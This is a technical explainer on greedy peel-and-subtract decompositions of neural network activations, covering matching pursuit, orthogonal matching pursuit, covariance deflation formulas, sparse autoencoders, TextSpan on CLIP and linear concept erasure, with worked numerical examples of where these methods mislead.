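# Greedy peel-and-subtract decompositions of neural network activations: what they can and cannot reveal

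## What peeling an activation means

A peel-and-subtract decomposition breaks a vector into parts one at a time. It finds the strongest component, subtracts it, and repeats this on what remains until little is left or it reaches a preset limit. The result is an ordered list of parts and a residual. Statisticians have used this approach since the 1930s and signal engineers since the 1990s. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, now apply it to the internal activity of language and vision models, hoping the parts will match whatever the network represents.

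The vectors are activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at one point for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or a piece of a word). *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses activations from three open language models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each activation has thousands of entries, but fewer than 5,000. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early researchers tried to interpret the entries one by one and found that a single neuron tends to respond to several kinds of input.

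### Features as directions

Most work on decomposition therefore starts from a different unit, the feature: a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. In the simplest account each feature has its own direction in activation space, a unit vector w, and the activation is a weighted sum:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input, and is zero when the feature is absent. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues split it into two claims: concepts combine by adding their vectors, and a concept's intensity corresponds to the scale of its vector.

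This account is a simplification. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular features in the language models Mistral and Llama. A circle spans two dimensions, so removing one direction at a time splits that one feature into two parts. Other researchers found features in small recurrent networks that don't fit in any linear subspace. Good evidence supports the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have directions, but the strong version, that all of them do, is false for at least some models. The field also lacks a satisfactory formal definition of a feature, as Sharkey and colleagues concede.

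If feature directions must be at right angles to one another, an activation can hold no more features than it has dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks exceed this limit by letting the directions overlap. The standard demonstration comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of feature values f into a shorter vector h = Wf and then rebuild the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In one model, f had 20 features and h had 5 dimensions. When most features were active most of the time, such models kept only as many features as h had dimensions. As the features became sparser, meaning more often zero, the models stored extra ones, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions along one line and then in tighter packings.

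An opposite pair places two non-negative features on one line, so that h = f₁ − f₂. If only the first is active, ReLU(h) returns it exactly, and if only the second is active, ReLU(−h) returns that one. Errors arise only when both are active, which happens one time in ten thousand if the features are independent and each is active one time in a hundred. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare readouts by the share of each feature's variance left unexplained. With a ReLU, that share goes to zero as the features get sparser, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of the variance unexplained.

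*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a middle range between no overlap and full packing, for the same toy model with equally important features. In this range, the represented features outnumber the dimensions, so their vectors have to overlap, but the model may still leave out some features. The off-diagonal entries of the matrix WᵀW measure the overlaps. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), these entries are small when the compression is mild and substantial when it is severe. It remains unsettled whether large trained networks really work like this or whether superposition is merely a useful way to think about them.

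For peeling, the overlap has a direct cost. Measure how much of feature 1 is in x by taking the inner product with its direction, and the answer is

w₁·x = f₁ + f₂(w₁·w₂) + f₃(w₁·w₃) + …

The terms after f₁ are interference from other features. If the feature directions are orthogonal, these terms are zero, and we can subtract one feature without changing the others. If the directions overlap, each other active feature slightly increases the amount we subtract if it points partly in the same direction, and slightly decreases it if it points partly in the opposite direction.

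### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Superposition also rules out principal component analysis (PCA), the statistician's usual tool. PCA looks for orthogonal directions of greatest variance, so in n dimensions it can return at most n of them. Sharkey and colleagues give this limit as a key reason the field moved to dictionaries. A dictionary is a set of candidate directions, called atoms, which usually have unit length and usually far outnumber the dimensions. The aim is to write any activation as a combination of a few atoms, and to have the atoms line up with the network's features.

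Someone has to supply the dictionary, and since 2023 that has mostly meant training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one wide hidden layer. In the general form that Engels and colleagues give, with the symbols shortened, it computes

h = σ(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dh + b

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a learned offset b from the activation, takes the inner product of the result with each row of the matrix E, adds a learned bias a, and passes the scores through a function σ that sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is an atom, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the atoms, weighted by their scores in h, plus b. Training adjusts E, D, a and b to make the squared error |x − x̂|² small while keeping h sparse.

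SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each atom and keeps only the scores that exceed their thresholds; its training loss penalizes each non-zero score. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of non-zero entries in h, which equals k for a TopK SAE. One SAE that Engels and colleagues examined has about 16,000 atoms and an L0 of about 60, so fewer than one atom in 250 is active on a typical token.

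An SAE scores all its atoms in one pass. It does not choose one, subtract it and look again. Peeling does exactly that.

### The loop, and the one thing it guarantees

Start with the whole activation as the residual, r₀ = x. Then repeat:

1. Pick a unit direction d.
2. Compute its coefficient, c = d·r, the inner product of the direction with the current residual.
3. Subtract: the new residual is r − cd.

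In matching pursuit, the best-known version, step 1 takes the atom with the largest |d·r|. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, give a looser rule that accepts any atom whose match is within a fixed factor of the best, which helps when the dictionary is too large to search in full. The loop ends when it meets some criterion, such as a target size for the residual or a cap on the number of parts.

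Expanding the square gives the new residual's length:

|r − cd|² = |r|² − 2c(d·r) + c²|d|²

Since d·r = c and |d| = 1, the right-hand side is |r|² − 2c² + c², and so

|r_new|² = |r|² − c²

Pati and colleagues call this energy conservation, where "energy" is the signal-processing term for squared length. It holds because the new residual is at right angles to the direction just removed. Applying it at every step gives |x|² = c₁² + c₂² + … + cₖ² + |rₖ|², so each part appears to account for a definite share of the activation.

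The derivation uses nothing about d except its length. The residual therefore shrinks at every step unless d is orthogonal to it, whether or not d represents anything in the network. For example, a network might write a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5, giving the two-dimensional activation x = (3, 4). Someone who doesn't know this might peel the vertical axis first, with a coefficient of 4, which reduces the squared length of the residual from 25 to 9. Peeling the horizontal axis then reduces it to 0. The two parts add up to x exactly, but neither is the feature.

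In high dimensions the effect is smaller per step but just as misleading. If x has 4,096 entries, a random direction removes on average 1/4,096 of its squared length. If we instead choose the best match at every step from 16,384 random directions, the first choice removes roughly 0.4 per cent, and a hundred steps remove about a fifth, although none of the directions is related to the network. The concern remains when the directions come from training. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

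The guarantee also depends on using the right coefficient. Subtract some other amount s of the same direction and the identity becomes

|r − sd|² = |r|² − c² + (s − c)²

The last term comes from subtracting the wrong amount. If s has the opposite sign to c, or is more than twice as large, the residual grows. In matching pursuit the term is always zero, because the algorithm recomputes c from the current residual at each step. An SAE estimates its coefficients with a trained encoder, so the term can be nonzero.

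### Three things that people peel

The word "peeling" covers operations on three different objects, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

Deflation removes a single direction from a whole dataset. If the activations are the rows of a matrix Y and v is a unit vector, deflation replaces Y with Y(I − vvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. Every row y becomes y − (v·y)v, which is step 3 of the loop with the same direction for all activations and a separate coefficient for each. *Deflation Methods for Sparse PCA* (Mackey, 2008) shows that this changes the covariance matrix A, the table of variances and covariances of the entries, to (I − vvᵀ)A(I − vvᵀ). This simplifies to A − λvvᵀ only when v is an eigenvector of A, a direction that A only stretches, by a factor λ. In that case, the variance along v drops to zero and all the other eigenvectors keep theirs, so the eigenvector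 with the next-largest variance comes first in the next round. Each round uses up a dimension, so deflation by orthogonal projection can list at most n directions, however many features the network has.

Each step of matching pursuit subtracts an atom from one activation. The dictionary is the same for every activation, but matching pursuit chooses atoms afresh for each one, so two tokens may have no atoms in common. The dictionary can hold many more atoms than there are dimensions, as superposition requires, but the decomposition is then not guaranteed to be the best one. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, note that finding the optimal expansion in a redundant dictionary is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. They offer the greedy loop as a workable substitute, though it can choose the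 wrong atoms when atoms overlap.

The largest part one can peel is the full reconstruction from a trained dictionary. One runs the SAE, computes x − x̂ for every activation, and treats these error vectors as a new dataset. One can then train a second SAE on them, as Engels and colleagues did with two components of one SAE's error. They call the variance that the SAE leaves unexplained "dark matter". Each peeled part is now a weighted sum of dozens of atoms plus an offset, and the energy identity no longer applies. Training makes the squared error small on average, but does not guarantee anything for an individual activation.

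### Measuring what remains

For a single activation one can quote |r|²/|x|², the share of squared length still in the residual. For a dataset the standard figure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = (sum of |x − x̂|² over the activations) / (sum of |x − x̄|² over the activations)

where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 means that the decomposition does no better than guessing the average every time, and a bad one can score above 1. FVU equals 1 − R², with R² the familiar measure of fit from regression.

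Two details can change the number. First, the denominator measures distance from the average, while |r|²/|x|² measures distance from zero, so when the activations share a large common offset, a residual can look tiny by the second measure and poor by the first. Second, the formula above pools the coordinates, so those with the most variance dominate. For their regressions onto whole vectors, Engels and colleagues instead compute R² for each coordinate and average the results, which weights every coordinate equally, so their figures are not interchangeable with pooled ones.

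FVU has the same limitation as the energy identity. If the data have zero mean and the user subtracts exact projections, each additional part lowers FVU or leaves it unchanged, whatever the directions are. Only the steepness of the FVU curve is informative, and only when compared with a baseline such as random directions.

### Where the methods come from

Jolliffe's *Principal Component Analysis* (2002) traces PCA to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. Pearson wanted to find the lines and planes that best fit a cloud of points. Hotelling wanted a smaller set of underlying variables, and he chose his components so that each in turn contributed as much as possible to the total variance. The subtraction A − λvvᵀ is now named after him. In signal processing, Mallat and Zhang's *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (1993) described a signal using waveforms from a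 redundant collection, selected one by one to match the signal's structure. Pati and colleagues proposed a refinement the same year and noted that matching pursuit is a special case of projection pursuit, an existing statistical technique. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to language models in 2023. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues called sparse dictionary learning, the family that includes SAEs, the most popular set of unsupervised decomposition methods in the field.

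### What a user has to find out

Hotelling wanted a compact summary of variance, and Mallat and Zhang wanted a compact description of a signal. They could judge success largely by how much the parts accounted for. Interpretability researchers want to draw conclusions about the network, so they also have to ask whether the network represents these properties along these directions or whether the directions are merely convenient for rebuilding x. The example of (3, 4) shows that accurate reconstruction is not enough evidence that the network uses those directions to represent the properties.

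The first part peeled from an activation is not necessarily the most important. Suppose an activation x is the sum of two features of equal strength 1, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so that x = (1.6, 0.8). Whichever feature the user peels first gets a coefficient of 1.6 and accounts for 80 per cent of the squared length of x. The other gets a coefficient of 0.64 and accounts for about 13 per cent. Since the features are equally strong, this difference comes entirely from the order of subtraction.

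The residual may contain features that the dictionary lacks, errors that the subtraction introduced, or structure that no short list of directions could capture. Its size alone is not enough to distinguish these. In the example just given, 7 per cent of the squared length remains after subtracting both features. The dictionary was complete and both directions were correct, so all of that remainder comes from subtracting the wrong amounts.

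## Subtracting a direction from a whole dataset

Statisticians usually deflate the covariance matrix A, not the activations. For a unit vector v, vᵀAv is the variance of the activations along v, and every deflation formula reduces it to zero. The formulas differ in how they change the rest of the matrix when v is not an eigenvector of A.

### Hotelling's formula

Hotelling's deflation subtracts the variance along v and touches nothing else:

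A′ = A − (vᵀAv)vvᵀ

For eigenvectors this is exact. Let v₁, …, vₙ be orthonormal eigenvectors of A with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ, and remove vⱼ. Since vⱼᵀAvⱼ = λⱼ,

A′vⱼ = λⱼvⱼ − λⱼvⱼ(vⱼᵀvⱼ) = 0

A′vᵢ = λᵢvᵢ − λⱼvⱼ(vⱼᵀvᵢ) = λᵢvᵢ for every other i

Only the eigenvalue of the removed direction changes. The first line requires Avⱼ to be a multiple of vⱼ, and the second requires the eigenvectors to be orthogonal. A direction from another source, such as an SAE atom or the weights of a trained classifier, generally meets neither condition.

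Mackey studied this problem in sparse PCA, which allows each component only a few non-zero entries to make it easier to read. For example, if the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the variance along v = (1, 0) is 2. Removing v with Hotelling's formula leaves the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), whose eigenvalues are 1.618 and −0.618. The negative eigenvalue means that the variance along some direction is negative, which is impossible for real data. The first coordinate also has zero variance but a covariance of 1 with the second, which is impossible too. Most sparse PCA algorithms assume a matrix without negative eigenvalues, and the leftover covariance can cause a later round to pick v again.

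### Repairs for other directions

Projection deflation, (I − vvᵀ)A(I − vvᵀ), avoids these faults. It amounts to subtracting (v·y)v from each activation y, so the result is always the covariance matrix of an actual dataset. In the example, it leaves the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

Schur complement deflation uses

A′ = A − AvvᵀA / (vᵀAv)

On centred data, Schur complement deflation amounts to replacing y with y − (v·y)Av/(vᵀAv). It measures the strength along v but subtracts along Av, which includes everything that tends to vary with that strength. In the example it leaves the rows (0, 0) and (0, 0.5), because the first coordinate linearly predicts half of the second one's variance. If a network has one feature for French text and another for accented letters, deflating by the first also removes much of the second, even if their directions are orthogonal.

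Removing several directions in a row can also restore variance that an earlier step removed. For example, projecting (1, 1)/√2 out of the identity matrix leaves all the data on the line through (1, −1). Removing (1, 0) next moves each point (a, −a) to (0, −a), which again has a component along (1, 1), and a quarter of the original variance in that direction returns. Mackey calls this double counting, because the first round had already removed part of (1, 0) and the second subtracted the whole of it.

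Orthogonalized deflation first removes the new direction's overlap with all earlier ones, then rescales the remainder to a unit vector q and deflates by q. In this example, q is (1, −1)/√2, and the second round leaves nothing, which is correct because the two directions span the plane. Schur complement deflation gives the same result without a separate orthogonalization step.

| Deflation | New matrix | No variance left along the subtracted direction | No covariance left with it | No negative variances | Earlier directions stay removed |
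|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotelling's | A − (vᵀAv)vvᵀ | yes | no | no | no |
| Projection | (I − vvᵀ)A(I − vvᵀ) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Schur complement | A − AvvᵀA/(vᵀAv) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Orthogonalized Hotelling's | A − (qᵀAq)qqᵀ | yes | no | no | no |
| Orthogonalized projection | (I − qqᵀ)A(I − qqᵀ) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Mackey tested the formulas on the pit-props data, a standard benchmark with 13 measurements on 180 timber mine props. He extracted six components with at most four non-zero entries each. The first six true principal components explain 87 per cent of the variance, the most any six directions can explain. With a sparse PCA algorithm called DCPCA, the six sparse components explained 73.4 per cent under Hotelling's deflation, 77.8 per cent under projection and 79.3 per cent under Schur complement deflation. They explained the least, 63.2 per cent, under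 orthogonalized Hotelling's deflation. Orthogonalizing prevents double counting, but q is still not an eigenvector, so the defects of Hotelling's formula remain.

The best methods ranked differently with a second algorithm, GSLDA. Hotelling's deflation reached 77.0 per cent, Schur complement 79.8 and projection 81.2. The best result, 82.2 per cent, came from what Mackey calls generalized deflation, which also changes the search to look in each round for the sparse direction that adds the most variance beyond what the earlier ones explain. The choice among the sound formulas mattered less than the choice of algorithm, but both runs give a reason to avoid Hotelling's formula for anything except eigenvectors.

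### When the direction is right and the remainder is wrong

Even a sound formula and a correct direction can leave a misleading remainder. Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2021), in *All sparse PCA models are wrong, but some are useful. Part II*, give an example with three variables and no noise. The variables are a, a + b and b, where a and b are independent. Two sparse directions generate these data exactly, (1, 1, 0)/√2 for a and (0, 1, 1)/√2 for b. Suppose the user has found the first one perfectly. Its inner product with the data is (2a + b)/√2, so projection subtracts a + b/2 from each of the first two variables and leaves

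(−b/2, b/2, b)

The first variable, which did not contain b before, now contains only b (with a minus sign that the paper omits). Camacho and colleagues give the example of b as the severity of a disease and the variables as candidate biomarkers. In that case, one correct round of peeling makes an irrelevant variable look like a marker of the disease.

Schur complement deflation doesn't help either, since it turns the first variable into (a − 2b)/5. To reach the correct remainder, (0, b, b), the user would have to subtract a instead of a + b/2, which requires knowing the second direction as well. The two directions have an inner product of 0.5, and this is the interference that superposition causes, here across a whole dataset.

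Camacho and colleagues propose two diagnostics for a different problem, in which subtracting a direction moves activations outside the space that the data span. One is the angle between a sparse direction and that space, and the other is the share of a component's variance that comes from outside it. Both are useful when there are fewer activations than dimensions. For example, if every activation lies along (1, 0) and the user removes (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1, 0) becomes (0.64, −0.48), although every activation's second coordinate was zero before. Someone who deflates a few hundred activations by a direction learned elsewhere risks this. In their experiments, values below 20 degrees and 20 per cent seemed reasonable, though they want more research on the thresholds. With many more activations than dimensions, the data usually span the whole space, so both diagnostics are zero and don't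 detect the transfer of b into the first variable.

### Why principal components mix features

A user could avoid all these problems by deflating only with eigenvectors, but when features overlap, the eigenvectors are not the features. Take two independent features with equal variance s², unit directions w₁ and w₂, and inner product ρ between them. The covariance matrix is

A = s²(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ)

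and so Aw₁ = s²(w₁ + ρw₂). This is a multiple of w₁ only if ρ is zero. The eigenvectors are instead w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂, up to scale, with eigenvalues s²(1 + ρ) and s²(1 − ρ). For the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the top component lies halfway between the two features, about 27 degrees from each, and accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. Hotelling's deflation removes it without any error, and neither round finds a feature.

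More data will not fix this, because PCA uses only the covariance matrix, and two orthogonal features with variances 1.6s² and 0.4s² would produce exactly the same one. To tell the two cases apart, a method has to use other information, such as the fact that each feature is usually zero.

PCA does worse when features are packed more tightly. If three features of equal variance s² lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the covariance matrix is 1.5s² times the identity, so every direction in the plane has the same variance. PCA still returns a first and second component, but random fluctuations in the sample determine their directions.

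Nearly equal variances cause almost as much trouble as equal ones. Suppose the true variances along two axes are 1.01 and 1.00, and the user estimates the covariance matrix from 10,000 independent tokens. The typical sampling error in the covariance between the axes is about 0.01, as large as the difference between the variances, and an error of that size alone tilts the top eigenvector by about 32 degrees. The order of such components and their directions within the plane are arbitrary, and only the plane is stable. A user can check for this by splitting the data in half, running PCA on each half, and comparing both the planes and the individual components.

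Khanna, Ghosh and colleagues show in *A Deflation Method for Structured Probabilistic PCA* how sequential deflation can fail. They simulated 100,000 points from two orthogonal components of equal variance plus noise, then extracted the components one at a time with probabilistic PCA, which treats the components as random variables. When they subtracted each estimate from the data before extracting the next, they got roughly (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, −0.1, 0), nearly the same direction twice. They attribute this partly to the noise and partly to the regularizing effect of the prior. When they forced the second component to be orthogonal to the first, the method recovered both.

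### How early errors spread

The eigengap, the difference between one eigenvalue and the next, also controls how much an error in one round can affect later ones. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, a small change in a matrix can rotate its top eigenvector by an angle whose sine is at most the size of the change divided by the eigengap. An error in the first direction leaves the deflated matrix slightly wrong, which rotates the next eigenvector, and removing that one adds to the error in the matrix.

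Liao, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *On the Error-Propagation of Inexact Hotelling's Deflation for Principal Component Analysis*, turned this argument into a bound. Write gⱼ = λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁ for the gaps, uₖ for the k-th true eigenvector and vₖ for the computed one. Let δᵢ be the error that the eigenvector routine makes in round i, relative to the exact top eigenvector of the matrix it receives. If all these errors are small enough,

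|vₖ − uₖ| ≤ 5 · Σᵢ (λᵢ/λₖ) · |δᵢ| · Πⱼ (3 + 2λⱼ/gⱼ)

where i runs from 1 to k, and j runs from i + 1 to k. In each factor, the 3 covers the error already in the matrix, and 2λⱼ/gⱼ covers the turning of the eigenvector. Small gaps make the factors large.

For the spectrum λⱼ = 1/j, the gap is 1/j − 1/(j + 1) = 1/(j(j + 1)). Hence λⱼ/gⱼ = j + 1, and each factor equals 3 + 2(j + 1) = 2j + 5. (Liao and colleagues print 2j + 3, which doesn't follow from their theorem.) An error in the first direction therefore enters the bound for the fifth with the multiplier

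5 · 5 · (9 · 11 · 13 · 15) = 482,625

The multiplier for the tenth direction is about 3.8 trillion. If the first error is 10⁻⁷, roughly the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, the bound on the error in the fifth direction is about 0.05. The bound for the tenth direction is greater than 2, the maximum distance between two unit vectors, so it gives no information.

This is an upper bound, which assumes that every error does the most damage it can. Liao and colleagues call the precision it requires "necessary", but an upper bound can only show that such precision is sufficient. They also simulated the spectrum 1/j in 100 dimensions using power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the matrix repeatedly until it settles on the top eigenvector. The overlap between the k-th computed direction and the j-th true one grew quickly only when k came close to j, so the errors stayed fairly local. A second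 theorem, specific to power iteration, replaces the long product with a factor of 8 per round. Between the first and tenth rounds, this gives about 134 million instead of 75 billion, though small gaps still increase the number of iterations needed.

The errors can still matter in practice. When Liao and colleagues clustered images of handwritten digits using eigenvectors from deflation, the clusters improved as they ran more iterations per eigenvector. *One Rank at a Time* (2025) finds the same dependence on gaps when a model learns a low-rank matrix one term at a time. *Provable Model-Parallel Distributed Principal Component Analysis with Parallel Deflation* (2025) describes a newer alternative that keeps re-estimating every component against the latest versions of the earlier ones, so an early error shrinks instead of staying fixed. *AdaPaD* (2026) applies this idea to fine-tuning by training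 several rank-one updates to a network in parallel.

For activations with a few thousand dimensions, an ordinary eigenvalue solver can compute all the components together, which makes such numerical errors negligible. They matter when the user finds each direction by an approximate search.

### Arrays with three indices

Researchers sometimes arrange activations in a three-way array, or tensor, with one index each for, for example, the prompt, the token position and the coordinate. A rank-one term is an outer product of three vectors, and the tensor's rank is the smallest number of such terms that add up to it exactly. For a matrix, subtracting the best rank-one approximation always lowers the rank by one, so a matrix of rank r reaches zero after r rounds.

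Stegeman and Comon (2009) proved in *Subtracting a best rank-1 approximation may increase tensor rank* that this fails for tensors as small as 2 × 2 × 2. One of their examples has two slices, the first with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the second with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). The tensor has rank 2, meaning that an exact decomposition needs two rank-one terms. Its best rank-one approximation consists of the entry 2 alone. Subtracting it reduces the sum of squared entries from 7 to 3 but leaves a tensor of rank 3.

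The example is typical, since the subtraction raises the rank to 3 for almost every real 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank 2. Deflation does work when orthogonal changes of basis can make the tensor diagonal, the counterpart of a matrix with orthogonal eigenvectors. *When does subtracting a rank-one approximation decrease tensor rank?* (2023) examines which other tensors repeated subtraction can reduce to zero. Anyone decomposing a three-way array of activations should either fit all the terms together or flatten the array into a matrix first.

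### Peeling attention heads with text

The best-known use of deflation on a vision model is TextSpan, an algorithm that gets its directions from text. It was applied to CLIP, which maps images and captions into one shared space, so that a picture of a dog lands near the words "a dog". In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) wrote CLIP's image vector as a sum of contributions from its parts, including its attention heads, the parallel units that move information between positions in the image. They found that the last four attention layers supply most of the direct contribution and used TextSpan to decompose each of the 64 heads in those layers.

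TextSpan starts with two lists of vectors, one head's outputs on many images and the CLIP vectors of 3,498 short descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT. In each round it

1. computes the inner product of every description with every head output,
2. picks the description whose inner products vary most across the images, and
3. projects that description's direction out of all the head outputs and all the remaining descriptions.

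Because step 3 also deflates the descriptions, each new direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones. TextSpan is therefore orthogonalized projection deflation with a fixed set of candidates, and a removed direction can't reappear.

For several heads the leading descriptions share an obvious theme, as with one head whose descriptions were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. To check how much the descriptions capture, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each head's 768-dimensional output with its projection onto 60 text directions, and replaced all other contributions with their averages. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, fell only from 75.25 to 72.77 per cent. Directions from the ChatGPT descriptions did better than both random vectors and common single words at every size tested, so the content of the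 descriptions contributes something beyond the benefit of peeling with any set of directions.

Gandelsman and colleagues also tested the heads' roles by intervening. On the Waterbirds dataset, models tend to misclassify water birds photographed on land. After the researchers averaged out the heads they had labelled as tracking location, accuracy on the lowest-accuracy group rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. Averaging out ten random heads gave 57.7 per cent in the best of five trials. This is good evidence about what whole heads do, but much weaker evidence about the individual directions within a head, because the experiment didn't separate them.

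After the first round, TextSpan's labels describe the original text and may not match the directions it removes. If it picks "a semicircular arch" and then "an oval", the second direction is only what remains of the oval vector after subtracting its overlap with the arch vector. TextSpan also doesn't rescale the description vectors after subtraction shortens them, so a description that mostly repeats earlier ones ranks low even if its remainder points along a direction of high variance.

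Some heads showed no clear theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right descriptions, or that some heads make sense only in combination. A follow-up, *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024), ran TextSpan on six CLIP models and had ChatGPT name the property shared by each head's descriptions, using five hand-labelled heads as examples. The two largest models scored 0.34 and 0.36 on the paper's entanglement measure, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 for the smaller ones, so TextSpan may give cleaner results on larger CLIP models.

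### Removing a property until no classifier finds it

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used deflation to remove a chosen property from a representation. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then projects every vector onto the space orthogonal to the classifier's weights. It repeats these steps on the projected vectors until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common class.

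Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to GloVe, an early set of vectors representing word meanings, using thousands of words with a male or female association. At first a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3 per cent, no better than chance. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 per cent, as they expected, because the method targets only linear classifiers. They concluded from their experiments that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions.

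Later work undermined that conclusion. Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that all classes have the same mean vector if and only if no linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex loss. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean, so if the means are equal, the predictor can't beat a constant guess. For a property with two classes, projecting out the difference δ between the class means makes them equal, so removing a single direction is enough.

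Iterative nullspace projection takes more rounds because it removes the direction of a classifier's weights, which favour coordinates with little noise, instead of the difference between the class means, δ. Suppose that δ = (1, 1) and that the variance within each class is 1 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second. The classical linear discriminant points along (4, 1). Projecting that out reduces the distance between the class means from 1.41 to 0.73, and the next classifier can use what is left. The number of rounds before a classifier fails therefore depends on the classifier and the procedure, and is not a count of the dimensions that the network uses for the property.

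In the experiments of *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one projection along the difference of means blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less. Nullspace projection scored better on one test of biased word associations. However, *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each of its rounds shortens the vectors, and enough rounds shrink them to zero.

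LEACE itself makes the smallest possible change, in mean squared distance, that equalizes the means. With two classes, overall mean μ and an invertible covariance matrix A, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − δ · (δᵀA⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀA⁻¹δ)

LEACE subtracts along δ but measures how much to subtract along A⁻¹δ. This is Schur complement deflation with v proportional to A⁻¹δ, since Av is then proportional to δ. Plain projection uses the same direction for both steps, and *MidSteer* (2026) shows that it coincides with LEACE when the data have zero mean and identity covariance. Real activations rarely meet these conditions, so projecting out a direction, as is usual, tends to change them more than necessary.

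Equal means are only a limited guarantee, as the 85 per cent for the nonlinear network already suggests. Ravfogel and colleagues noted that a classifier may be unable to recover gender across a whole dataset but still recover it among the nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines this gap and adds that a linear score can still rank members of one class above the other when the means agree, because ranking depends on more than averages. Erasure can also remove too much. If the property correlates with something the user wants to keep, LEACE removes part of that as well. SPLINCE, a later method, adds the constraint that the covariance with a chosen task label must stay the same. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) contrasts these covariance-based methods with RLACE, which trains a linear predictor against a projection of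 limited rank that is optimized to make the predictor fail.

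## Picking atoms one at a time for a single activation

When matching pursuit decomposes a single activation, each subtraction also changes how well the other atoms match the residual, including atoms already picked, because the atoms overlap. The common versions of the algorithm all pick the atom d with the largest |d·r|, where r is the residual, and differ in how they update the coefficients afterwards. Below, n is the number of dimensions, N is the number of atoms in the dictionary, and k is the number of atoms in the decomposition.

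### Updating the coefficients

Plain matching pursuit updates only the coefficient of the atom it has just picked. The new residual r is orthogonal to that atom, but usually not to earlier ones. If the last pick was a and the new one is b with coefficient c, subtracting cb changes a·r from 0 to −c(a·b), so the algorithm may have to pick a again. For an activation in the plane of two atoms with overlap ρ, the algorithm alternates between them, and each step after the first multiplies the length of the residual by ρ. With ρ = 0.9, shrinking the residual tenfold takes 22 steps.

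Most of the cost lies in the search, which needs d·r for every atom. With 16,384 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, one search takes 67 million multiplications, as much as one pass through the encoder of an SAE of that size, so 60 picks cost as much as 60 passes. A user can avoid this by storing the overlaps between all pairs of atoms. After picking atom b with coefficient c, the inner product for any atom a is

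a·r_new = a·r − c(a·b)

and each step after the first search takes only N multiplications. The stored table has N² entries, about 1 gigabyte for 16,384 atoms but 4 terabytes for a million.

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) picks atoms by the same rule but then refits all the coefficients by least squares, so the new residual is orthogonal to every atom picked so far. OMP therefore never picks an atom twice, and it reaches a residual of zero after at most n steps if the dictionary spans the space. Pati and colleagues showed how to update the fit without solving it from scratch. Let γ be the part of the new atom d that the earlier atoms can't explain:

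γ = d − (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …)

The new atom gets the coefficient (d·r)/|γ|², and each earlier coefficient falls by bᵢ times that amount. The squared length of the residual drops by (d·r)²/|γ|², compared with (d·r)² for matching pursuit. Since |γ| is at most 1, a given pick always shrinks the residual at least as much in OMP as in matching pursuit.

The drawback is that a part no longer has a fixed share of the activation. Its coefficient changes whenever a later atom overlaps with it, and the squared coefficients no longer add up to the explained portion of the activation's squared length.

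A refit with k atoms adds roughly kn multiplications, far fewer than a full search requires. Whether OMP or matching pursuit needs less computation overall depends on the signal. In one of Pati and colleagues' tests, with a dictionary of 351 wavelets, OMP took fewer steps than matching pursuit but needed three to eight times as much computation to reach a given error. In another, where the signal was a combination of three atoms, OMP finished in three steps and matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much computation.

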